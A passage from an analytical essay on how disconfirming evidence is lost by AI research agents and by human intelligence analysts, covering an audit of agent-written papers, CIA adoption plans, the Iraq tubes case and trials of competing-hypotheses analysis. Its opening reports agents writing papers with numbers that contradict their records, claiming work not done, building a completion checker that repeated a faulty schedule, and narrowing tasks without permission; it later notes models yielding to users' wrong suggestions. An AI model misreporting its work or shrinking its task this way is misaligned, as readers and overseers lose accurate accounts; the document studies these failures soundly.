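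None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. Ninety papers did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these faults. Each agent wrote 15 papers, and the table shows that results differed greatly between agents.

| Agent | Papers that failed the integrity check | Papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence |
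|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 14 |

When a paper reports a number that contradicts the agent's records, evidence is lost at the last of the five points, the final report. The correct result is in the agent's files, but someone who reads only the paper will not see it. The judge found no such contradictions in GPT-6-Astra's papers, which suggests that current agents can avoid this. However, the judge was also GPT-6-Astra. It graded every paper four times, which reduces random error but would not correct a tendency to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

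The counts combine errors that favour the agent's method with errors that count against it, so they show that many papers were unreliable but not that the errors were mostly in one direction. A narrower category, misleading comparisons or conclusions, applied to 21 papers.

Lee and colleagues also read the traces behind 64 of the papers. In 58 they found what they call *lenient self-verification*, which means either treating a limited check as proof that the whole task is complete or accepting a result as satisfactory despite evidence to the contrary. Only the second behaviour concerns disconfirming evidence, but the total of 58 combines both. They did not audit any human scientists for comparison.

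In one of their examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that used the same faulty schedule to check whether the experiments were complete. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. An assistant could make the same mistake with an analyst's file if it checked a finished report against its own list of sources, because the check would miss any source left off the list.

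The audit also found *insufficient backtracking*, which means recognizing that the work falls short and carrying on anyway, in 34 of the 64 traces. In one, GPT-5.6-Sol's method beat the standard method on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it, and worse on all three new materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent stopped and wrote a paper that acknowledged these shortcomings. The researchers count this as a failure because the task was to find a better method. By an analyst's standards it is closer to a success, because the contrary results reached the reader. The rate of insufficient backtracking therefore doesn't measure how often agents suppress evidence.

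In 21 traces, the agent narrowed the task without permission, such as by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. This can prevent contrary evidence from being produced. In the warehouse case, an assistant that decided not to request the laboratory analysis would have no petrol result to leave out.

Giving an agent more time did not seem to help. Across papers by the same agent, longer runs were no more likely to meet the conditions than shorter ones.

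### What only a trace or only a test can reveal

A trace can show that an agent had a result at one step and had stopped using it by a later one, while a reader of the final answer alone would have to guess. Traces can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. A researcher designing an experiment on contrary evidence would probably not have thought of Claude Fable 5's faulty completion checker.

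But a trace contains only what the agent encountered. If a search never returned the contrary document, the trace will look like a sound investigation with consistent results. The reader also has to decide afterwards which results count as contrary, and usually has no matched supporting results to compare them with. Controlled tests define the contrary items and their supporting matches in advance. They can also show that an item's direction, supporting or contrary, caused the agent's response, as when Zhang and Li reversed the data and kept the question the same. But the situations they create, such as the single false review in *DRNoise*, may be rare in practice.

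### Adoption by the CIA

Researchers set the tasks for all of these agents. Much less is public about the assistants that intelligence agencies use daily. The CIA has talked about its plans, mostly in speeches. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. They would also triage material and flag trends. Ellis said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

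Ellis also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human helped write it and that the AI coworkers should be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

These plans cover several stages where evidence can be lost. An assistant that triages incoming reports and then helps draft the key judgments could drop a contrary item at either step, and the key judgments are the part of a report that a busy reader is most likely to see. Comparing a draft with professional standards could catch a missing alternative hypothesis, but only if the tool checks for one. It could not recover a report set aside in triage unless the tool had access to the discarded material.

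In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" instead of waiting for risk-free technology. He also said that good intelligence would always need human judgment. The speech includes no figures for accuracy or omission, and neither do the two news reports about Ellis. Course correction depends on noticing errors, and it is hard to notice that a report is missing.

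### Practitioners' arguments

Intelligence officers have written about this problem, but they argue from experience rather than measurement. Two September 2026 essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, take different approaches to it. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't watch another government's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret them. On that view, an analyst who uses an assistant delegates a second time. If the assistant drops a contrary report, the policymaker is relying on an analyst who doesn't know the report exists.

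Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward fast, easily readable work can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a conclusion. Edmondson attributes these pressures to the structure of the platforms rather than anyone's intention, and says they rarely produce an immediate error. If that is right, an agency that counts only the mistakes it discovers soon after publication will underestimate the problem. But the claim is also hard to test, because a lack of visible errors fits both a slow decline in judgment and no decline.

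Other writers in the journal are more worried about moving too slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the US intelligence community risks becoming obsolete unless it changes how it works. The two positions are compatible, since an agency could adopt assistants quickly and still sample what they leave out. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that a main constraint is now tradecraft, the profession's working methods, rather than the technology.

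In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) says an analyst's central tasks include deciding between competing interpretations and surfacing dissent. Pfaff also maintains that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model asked whether it can reason will respond that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Whether an assistant thinks also matters little to whether dissent reaches the reader, since it can pass on a dissenting report or drop it either way.

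Two practitioners' accounts in the defence magazine War on the Rocks deal with triage. One (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which people never see the alternatives, so telling them to think harder about the options in front of them will not help. The essay distinguishes this from *automation bias*, in which a person gives too much weight to a machine's recommendation while the alternatives remain visible. According to the essay, the trap arises because institutions value speed and apparent certainty above deliberation, and it should not be treated as a software fault.

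The other is an account in War on the Rocks (2026) of a training exercise in which a system watched a hotel's security cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The person didn't match the patterns the system had learned, so it moved that camera's feed below those with more confident matches. This was a surveillance system rather than a language model summarizing reports, but it illustrates how ranking items by confidence can make an important but unusual one easy to miss.

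Evidence can also disappear without any AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that finished reports usually leave out the alternative hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered. It proposes using AI tools to record this reasoning so that others can search and audit it. An assistant could then make contrary evidence easier to find, provided the record draws on the full file rather than the assistant's own selection.

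### Open-source intelligence systems

Researchers have published more about *open-source intelligence*, which uses publicly or commercially available information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a platform that monitors the social network X and analyses geopolitical events in real time. The thesis reports that the design of the system around the model affected the results, and that the platform was weak at handling adversarial content and at producing analysis. The first weakness matters here because an adversary can plant posts that contradict a true account.

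Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, surveyed 74 studies, 14 of them on unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. They found plenty of work on collecting and analysing information but much less on verifying or reporting it. More than twenty studies named hallucination as a concern. Of the 48 studies they examined in detail, only one measured a hallucination rate for an open-source intelligence system.

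That system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a private set of documents, had a hallucination rate of 4% and a citation accuracy of 96%. It also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The first two figures would not reveal an omission like the one in Guan's drug-recall example, because they cover only statements in the output.

The survey sorts the field into eleven categories, including agents, prompting, evaluation and risks. None is devoted to showing analysts where sources disagree. The closest technique is checking a draft against stored or retrieved information. An agent from Tsinghua University compares its output with a *knowledge graph*, a database of people, organizations and other entities and the relationships between them, which it builds up as it works. Another method looks up evidence for each claim in a chain of reasoning and revises the claims that fail. Such checks can remove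 errors, but if a new report contradicts the database, a system that changes the new claim to match the old one resolves the conflict without reporting it.

Palmieri and colleagues also note that researchers tested the agents only on material they assumed was genuine. The survey describes an earlier experiment in which ten professional threat hunters judged fake cyber threat reports to be genuine about as often as real ones. The fakes came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. An agent that collects from the same public channels could store such a report and then use it to "correct" accurate ones.

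The survey recommends that, for now, models help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. Because the assistant would handle search and triage, an agency that divides the work this way would also need someone to examine samples of what the assistant passed over or set aside.

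## Human analysts' failures compared with those of models

Intelligence analysts lost contrary evidence long before they used language models, so an agency deciding how far to trust an assistant needs to know how people fail at the same work. Official inquiries into two intelligence failures traced individual items of evidence through the system, and experiments give some idea of how strong the underlying tendency is.

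### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. The agencies disagreed about whether the tubes were meant to be rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, or casings for ordinary battlefield rockets. Using them in centrifuges would suggest that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

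The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) shows that the correct explanation for the tubes was available early. The CIA's first assessment, on 10 April 2001, said they had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", but gave no detailed reasons. A day later the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, judged another use more likely. Within a month its analysts had identified that use as an 81 mm rocket that Iraq already made. International inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes for the rocket at a factory in Baghdad in 1996. The alloy and dimensions Iraq had declared for those tubes were the same as those of the tubes it now wanted.

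One would expect this match if the new tubes were for rockets, but it would be an odd coincidence if they were for centrifuges.

The CIA's analysts discounted the evidence that Iraq's tubes were for rockets because they expected Iraq to deceive them. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agencies did not want to miss another. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report (2005), describes how analysts came to treat the rocket explanation as a "cover story". This reasoning is sound for Iraq's own claim that the tubes were for rockets, which had a likelihood ratio of about 1 because Iraq would have made it whether or not it was true. But the same reasoning can't explain away the tubes that inspectors had found five years before the dispute began. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove, because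 analysts counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour.

One CIA analyst had a more specific reason for doubt. He told Senate staff that the inspectors' tests had found no high-strength aluminium among the older tubes. But the inspectors had tested different tubes from the same site.

Much of the evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges fit rockets almost as well. Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge if Iraq modified them, but they could also work as rocket casings. CIA analysts took the price, up to $17.50 per tube, as a sign of a special national project. But a US manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for similar tubes without Iraq's tight tolerances.

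The CIA never obtained the exact specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested getting them in early September 2002, but according to the WMD Commission, the agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst instead told Senate staff that two requests to the foreign government concerned had been unsuccessful. If the commission is right, this was premature closure at the search stage, and it excluded evidence that would have pointed directly to the correct answer, that the tubes were for rockets.

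### From the experts' dissent to the public paper

Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA wrote at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. The CIA's director testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002.

In October 2002 the agencies published a National Intelligence Estimate, a report of their joint judgment. Its drafters took the majority view of the tubes from a CIA paper. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau added long dissents. The table shows what readers of each document learned about the rocket explanation.

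| Document | Treatment of the rocket explanation |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy analysis, August 2001 | Eight pages on the tubes' likely use, including the matching alloy and dimensions |
| Key judgments of the estimate, 1 October 2002 | One sentence in brackets: the department thinks the tubes are probably not part of the nuclear programme |
| Public white paper, 4 October 2002 | "Some" specialists believe the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
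| CIA review of Iraq's weapons declaration, 17 December 2002 | No mention |

The estimate still contained the full dissents in its later pages, but a State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many people never read past the key judgments. Readers of the white paper could not look up the dissents. Because it omitted the dissenting department's name, they also could not tell that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

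The word "most" was misleading too. The majority that favoured the centrifuge explanation in the estimate included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyse it from all sources. The four agencies that do all-source analysis were evenly split. The white paper attributed the centrifuge explanation to "most intelligence specialists", although Department of Energy officials later told the committee that the vast majority of scientists at the department and its laboratories rejected the CIA's view.

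The December review, titled "U.S. Analysis", reached the president before the two dissenting agencies could comment on the draft. A State Department analyst complained by e-mail. The CIA then used the review to prepare talking points, dated 30 December, and again left out the dissents.

Officials gave the committee practical reasons for the cuts in the white paper. They said they kept disagreements between agencies out of public documents because Iraq might learn which cover story American experts would believe. The removal of phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" began with style advice from a senior officer, who told the drafter to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name would be on the paper. As a result, the paper stated as fact the judgment that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and larger than before.

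The drafters also removed an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, and a footnote in which the Air Force doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise the two sets of key judgments were almost identical in layout and substance, so the drafters had mainly cut doubts and dissents. Those cuts count as suppression even if the drafters' only motives were style and secrecy.

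### Signs of attack in October 1973

Analysts saw a threat in the tubes that did not exist, whereas in 1973 Israeli analysts missed a real one through similar reasoning. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, even though Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass near the front lines.

The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, traced much of the failure to an assumption known as "the Concept", which was that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and neutralize the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The assumption had some success earlier, in the spring of 1973, when the head of military intelligence correctly judged that an alarm would not lead to war.

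Analysts found a harmless explanation for each new sign. They attributed the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal to a large exercise, which Egypt was using as cover. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. Troops are likely to mass before either an exercise or an invasion, so each explanation was reasonable on its own. It was harder to explain why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries two days before the attack.

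Military intelligence reported the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. Its assessment of 5 October described Egyptian preparations that could indicate an offensive, and still concluded that an attack was unlikely. In one case, contrary evidence did not reach headquarters. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote twice in the first days of October that the Egyptian exercise might conceal preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the warnings on.

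### An experiment with sixty items of evidence

Inquiries examine cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often analysts treat evidence this way. The WMD Commission calls hindsight an occupational hazard for such inquiries. Experiments avoid this problem, although few have used anything like an analyst's file.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to assess the cause of a 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags too hard, static electricity might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause.

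Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the three causes by how likely they thought each was. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each cause, from −2 to +2. Half the participants used a competing-hypotheses matrix as they read, with mixed results.

Participants almost never mistook the direction of the evidence. Of their 984 ratings of items that the researchers considered relevant to a cause, only 14 had the opposite sign to the researchers' own. The bias appeared in the strength of the ratings. Participants who favoured a cause after one round tended to rate the next round's evidence as more favourable to that cause. The correlation was 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) after the researchers removed the 14 reversals. With all the evidence included, it was 0.47 for participants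 without analytic experience and 0.23 for those with it.

These correlations do not prove that earlier beliefs changed the ratings. Someone who generally finds mechanical explanations convincing might favour the ramming theory after the first round and also rate later evidence for it highly, without the first judgment influencing the second. The study also combined nine correlations from the same 24 people as though they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

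Cheikes and colleagues also describe a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, who asked pairs of Army intelligence analysts to predict which of three routes an enemy would take. Each new batch of 15 reports contained three supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones. The analysts' confidence tended to rise, even though such balanced evidence gave them no reason to become more confident. They usually recognized a contrary report as contrary, but gave it less weight. Sometimes they took it for deliberate deception, as the CIA's analysts did with the tubes.

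### Misleading findings and missing knowledge

In the medical trial by Al Essa and colleagues, each student diagnosed 12 cases. Four had no misleading finding, four had one at the start and four had one at the end. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has abdominal pain caused by cirrhosis of the liver, but his history mentions an operation for prostate cancer. A student who focuses on that detail may diagnose recurrent cancer.

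| Misleading finding | Diagnostic accuracy | Diagnoses matching the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

Students read faster after an early misleading finding, which the researchers took as a sign of premature closure. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions could have amplified this effect. Students had to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and bear in mind that first impressions are often correct.

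In a commentary on the trial, Norman offers an explanation that involves no bias. A student cannot know that the researchers inserted one finding to mislead, so the finding is simply more clinical information. Even a perfectly rational reasoner would raise the probability of a disease after reading a finding that suggests it. Norman reports using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and getting results that fit this explanation.

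A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer whatever the order of the findings, so it can't explain a difference between early and late placement, as Norman concedes. But the difference in accuracy between those two conditions, 11% against 17%, was not statistically significant. The main evidence for premature closure is therefore a reduction of about a twentieth of a second in the time spent per word.

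Al Essa and colleagues emphasize knowledge more than faulty reasoning. They cite their earlier research, in which misleading findings had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. The student trial did not vary what participants knew, so it can't test this idea. However, the students' accuracy was 27% even without a misleading finding, which suggests that many lacked the necessary knowledge. The same may be true of models, since reference notes on distinguishing findings helped Feng and colleagues' diagnostic system more than a second reviewer did.

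If lack of knowledge is the main problem, warning people about bias will not help much. Norman finds little evidence that teaching doctors to recognize particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. Even experts reviewing the same cases have failed to agree on which biases were present.

### How common bias is among analysts

Some psychologists who study intelligence work argue that analysts are less biased than they are usually portrayed. Many agencies train analysts on the assumption that they rely on quick intuition and favour evidence that supports their first idea. In a survey, 113 British analysts reported using deliberate strategies more often than intuitive ones at three stages of their work, and about equally often at the other three. However, people may not describe their own habits accurately.

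Stronger evidence comes from a study published in 2024, in which 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked through short problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. The problems were designed so that people's answers would show which evidence they had counted. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% relied only on contrary evidence. When the credibility of the items changed, 83% changed their answer.

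A mostly student group at a British university did worse than the analysts. On one of the same problems, 57% of its 161 members chose the answer that indicates they relied only on supporting evidence. Two thirds of the group saw the evidence in a different layout from the analysts, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

These results count against the claim that most analysts ignore contrary evidence. They are weaker evidence about analysts who already believe something, because the problems gave participants no earlier conclusion to defend and labeled each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. In the dispute over the tubes, the agencies disagreed about exactly what such labels should be. Participants in the USS Iowa experiment had to judge the evidence themselves after forming a view, and they did show the bias, though it was weaker in people with analytic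 experience.

Both findings can be true, because experienced analysts may weigh a clearly labelled file fairly and still undervalue an ambiguous report that conflicts with what they believe. Cheikes and colleagues recognised that this is hard to judge from famous failures. They cited the Iraq inquiry as evidence of confirmation bias, but added that choosing such anecdotes might itself be an example of that bias.

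### How models compare

In the Iraq case, analysts lost disconfirming evidence when they searched for information, weighed it and wrote the final report, and experiments have found that models lose evidence at all three stages. Their failures are most alike at the weighing stage. Participants in the USS Iowa experiment rarely misjudged whether an item supported or contradicted a hypothesis, and in the invented-word puzzles GPT-5-mini usually recognized when an update contradicted its answer but seldom revised the answer. Because the people and models did different tasks, these results suggest a similar weakness but can't show which has it more severely.

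When summarizing, models can omit disputes they have no stake in, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with most of the conflicts in Guan's news stories. There is no comparable count for people, and the white paper is a single document written under unusual conditions.

**Motive and pressure.** Human analysts have careers, employers and political superiors. Neither the Senate Intelligence Committee nor the WMD Commission found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. But Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift from earlier assessments to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

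Pressure can also influence analysts without an order. A Department of Energy analyst denied that the department had faced any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department had rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the overall conclusion on other grounds that the commission found flimsy.

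A model has no career to protect, but it can still respond to what a user appears to want. A user's wrong suggestion made the GPT-5.6 models much less accurate, though several Claude models lost no accuracy. An analyst under pressure could pass an agency's preferences on to an assistant through the wording of a request. This is plausible, but only the effect of a user's suggestion has been measured.

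Models often respond more readily than people to advice about evidence. Specific instructions about checking sources made GPT-5.4 far more accurate when a false document was present, whereas Norman found little benefit from teaching doctors about biases. These measured results come from very different interventions. Doctors have to remember a general lesson months later in a busy clinic, while the model received its instructions with the task. Models also vary in how they respond, and an instruction to look for contrary evidence made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate.

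Human analysts and models can both follow a harmless instruction too literally. Removing "we" made the judgments sound certain, though the officer who advised it had not asked for that. Similarly, a request for "only the full name" almost eliminated GPT-5.2's mentions of a second candidate. Before adopting an instruction, an agency can test it by running a model on hundreds of files, which is much harder to do with staff.

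The Senate committee could reconstruct the history of the tubes because people had left drafts, e-mails and dissenting papers, and its staff could question more than 200 witnesses. It received about 45,000 pages. But the White House refused to give it the president's daily briefs, and most analysts leave no note of a report they read and dismissed.

An assistant can keep a more complete record than a human analyst can, including every query, search result and document it opened. Investigators can also remove one item from the file and run the task again, which they can't do with an analyst who already knows the outcome. This advantage is mostly theoretical. It depends on the agency saving the record and the discarded documents, and investigators may not be able to tell from a log of actions why a model gave an item little weight.

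Analysts who rely on the same assistant share its errors. Suppose each of five analysts has a 20% chance of missing a crucial report. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If all five rely on a summary from one assistant with the same 20% chance of omitting the report, they will all miss it in one case in five.

Human errors are not fully independent either. CIA analysts became more confident about the tubes because the Army's weapons experts agreed with them. But those experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket and had heard about the Department of Energy's position only from agencies that rejected it. On biological weapons, almost 100 reports about mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. The agencies did not all agree about the tubes because two had reached their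 own view.

The danger of many analysts sharing one model has so far been inferred from arithmetic. Its size depends on how much the model's omissions vary between runs and between requests. In Xiao and colleagues' searches, the skew from early stopping was mostly random, so repeating a search might recover some of what it missed. The skew from the choice of documents was much more repeatable. Switching to another model may not solve the problem, because models share some tendencies. All seven that Yang and colleagues tested relied most heavily on the first source they read. A colleague who reads the original documents without seeing the assistant's summary is more likely to make different mistakes.

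## Trials of the competing-hypotheses matrix with people

Intelligence agencies have tried to prevent such errors by giving analysts set procedures to follow. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer set out in his book. The analyst compares every item of evidence with every hypothesis in a table, or matrix, and rejects the hypotheses with the most evidence against them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a 2004 US law made such structured techniques compulsory in intelligence production. Official handbooks in both the US and the UK recommend ACH.

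Heuer called the procedure "surprisingly effective" and "proven" in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Later experiments have given little support to that claim.

### Heuer's eight steps

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. Take one row at a time and judge how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
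4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove items that do not help to separate them.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Heuer concentrated on evidence against each hypothesis because supporting evidence often fits its rivals too, as a fever fits many illnesses. A symptom that the favoured illness rarely causes is more informative. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of his book, he tells analysts to pay particular attention to evidence that makes some hypotheses less likely than others. Working along the matrix row by row helps because the analyst has to ask how well each item of evidence fits every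 hypothesis.

Later versions turned this advice into a score. The analyst gives each cell a mark from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative marks. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

### The warehouse fire in a matrix

The investigator of the warehouse fire has nine reports that each favour an electrical fault (H1) over arson (H2) by 1.2 to 1, and a laboratory report of petrol that favours arson by 20 to 1. She could defend marking each weak report as either neutral for arson or inconsistent with it. Old wiring, for example, is slightly less likely in a building burned down by an arsonist than in one burned down by an electrical fault. She might mark it neutral because the difference is small, or inconsistent because there is a difference.

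| Evidence | H1 | H2, weak reports marked neutral | H2, weak reports marked inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reports of old wiring, flickering lights and the like | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
| Laboratory report of petrol | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against the hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If she marks the weak reports neutral, no evidence counts against arson and it ranks first. This agrees with Bayes' rule, which gives the electrical fault (H1) a probability of 0.21. If she marks them inconsistent with arson, the electrical fault ranks first, with one item against it and nine against arson. Marking the petrol "highly inconsistent" with the electrical fault changes the totals to −2 and −9 but doesn't change the ranking.

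The check in step 6 may not reveal the mistake. Under the second marking, removing the laboratory report leaves H1 with no items against it and H2 with nine. The conclusion stays the same, so the report looks unimportant even though it is the one item that should decide the case.

### Early trials

In a 1999 trial by Folker, ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. Each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence. Cheikes and colleagues tested ACH on a larger set of evidence about the USS Iowa explosion. Half the participants took an ACH tutorial, then filled in a matrix as they read. The other half filled in the same matrix only after they had read everything and given their final judgment.

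Overall, the correlation between participants' confidence in a cause and their later ratings of evidence for it was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without ACH, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results depended on participants' experience.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

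ACH seems to have helped the novices a great deal but not the experienced analysts at all. However, the evidence for this benefit comes from 12 people, and timing could explain part of it. The novices without ACH rated the evidence after reaching a final view, which may have influenced their ratings. The researchers found no effect of timing, but they tested for one only among the experienced participants.

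ACH also did little to change first impressions. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the early items favoured the ramming and sabotage theories, but they judged that the evidence as a whole favoured static electricity. Both groups still gave ramming the highest average confidence at the end. Participants sometimes read a meaning into an item that was irrelevant to a hypothesis, and with ACH these errors were less skewed towards support. Participants without ACH took the item as support in 61 of 78 such cases, compared with 53 of 101 for those with ACH.

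*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews several other small trials. In one, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every group, and it was stronger where members started with similar beliefs. Another set of trials compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers, and ACH did not consistently do better.

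### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who averaged 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to take a half-day course and then use ACH on a test problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course later.

The problem concerned a man captured in a fictional region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda but only 10% of the Acanda were under 40. They also knew which characteristics the man had, and they had to estimate the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives Conda the highest probability, 46%.

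On average, the ACH group's estimates were off by 0.26 and the other group's by 0.21. Random numbers would have been off by 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence that ACH did not help than that it did harm. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, with an average total of 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

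ACH did improve participants' ability to judge how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for participants who did not use ACH. But ACH users who judged usefulness better were hardly more accurate in their final estimates, whereas in the other group, participants who judged usefulness better also tended to make more accurate estimates. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and recommend repeating the test.

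Dhami and colleagues examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the items were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier marks | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
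| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some denominators are smaller because not everyone's work was clear enough to classify. The ACH users did more of what the course taught, but they were much more likely to ignore the population figures, which ACH does not cover. Five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence, and 19 combined evidence for and against. Of the 25 people without ACH training, 14 drew a matrix in the ACH layout anyway.

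### Uncertain sources and other layouts

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used verbal reports from sources of varying quality. They asked 227 Canadian university graduates, who were not analysts, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and statements from two informants, with NATO's standard grades for source reliability and claim credibility. In one case, an informant of unknown reliability said the suspect was a street artist, and a completely reliable one said he belonged to a gang.

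The cases had no known answers, so the researchers tested whether people reasoned consistently. Before seeing any case, participants stated the probability they attached to words such as "likely" and to each grade. The researchers put those numbers into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the participants' later judgments. Both groups' choice of the likelier hypothesis matched the calculation in roughly 65% of cases. Both groups were also far too cautious, giving probabilities much closer to 50% than their own earlier numbers implied.

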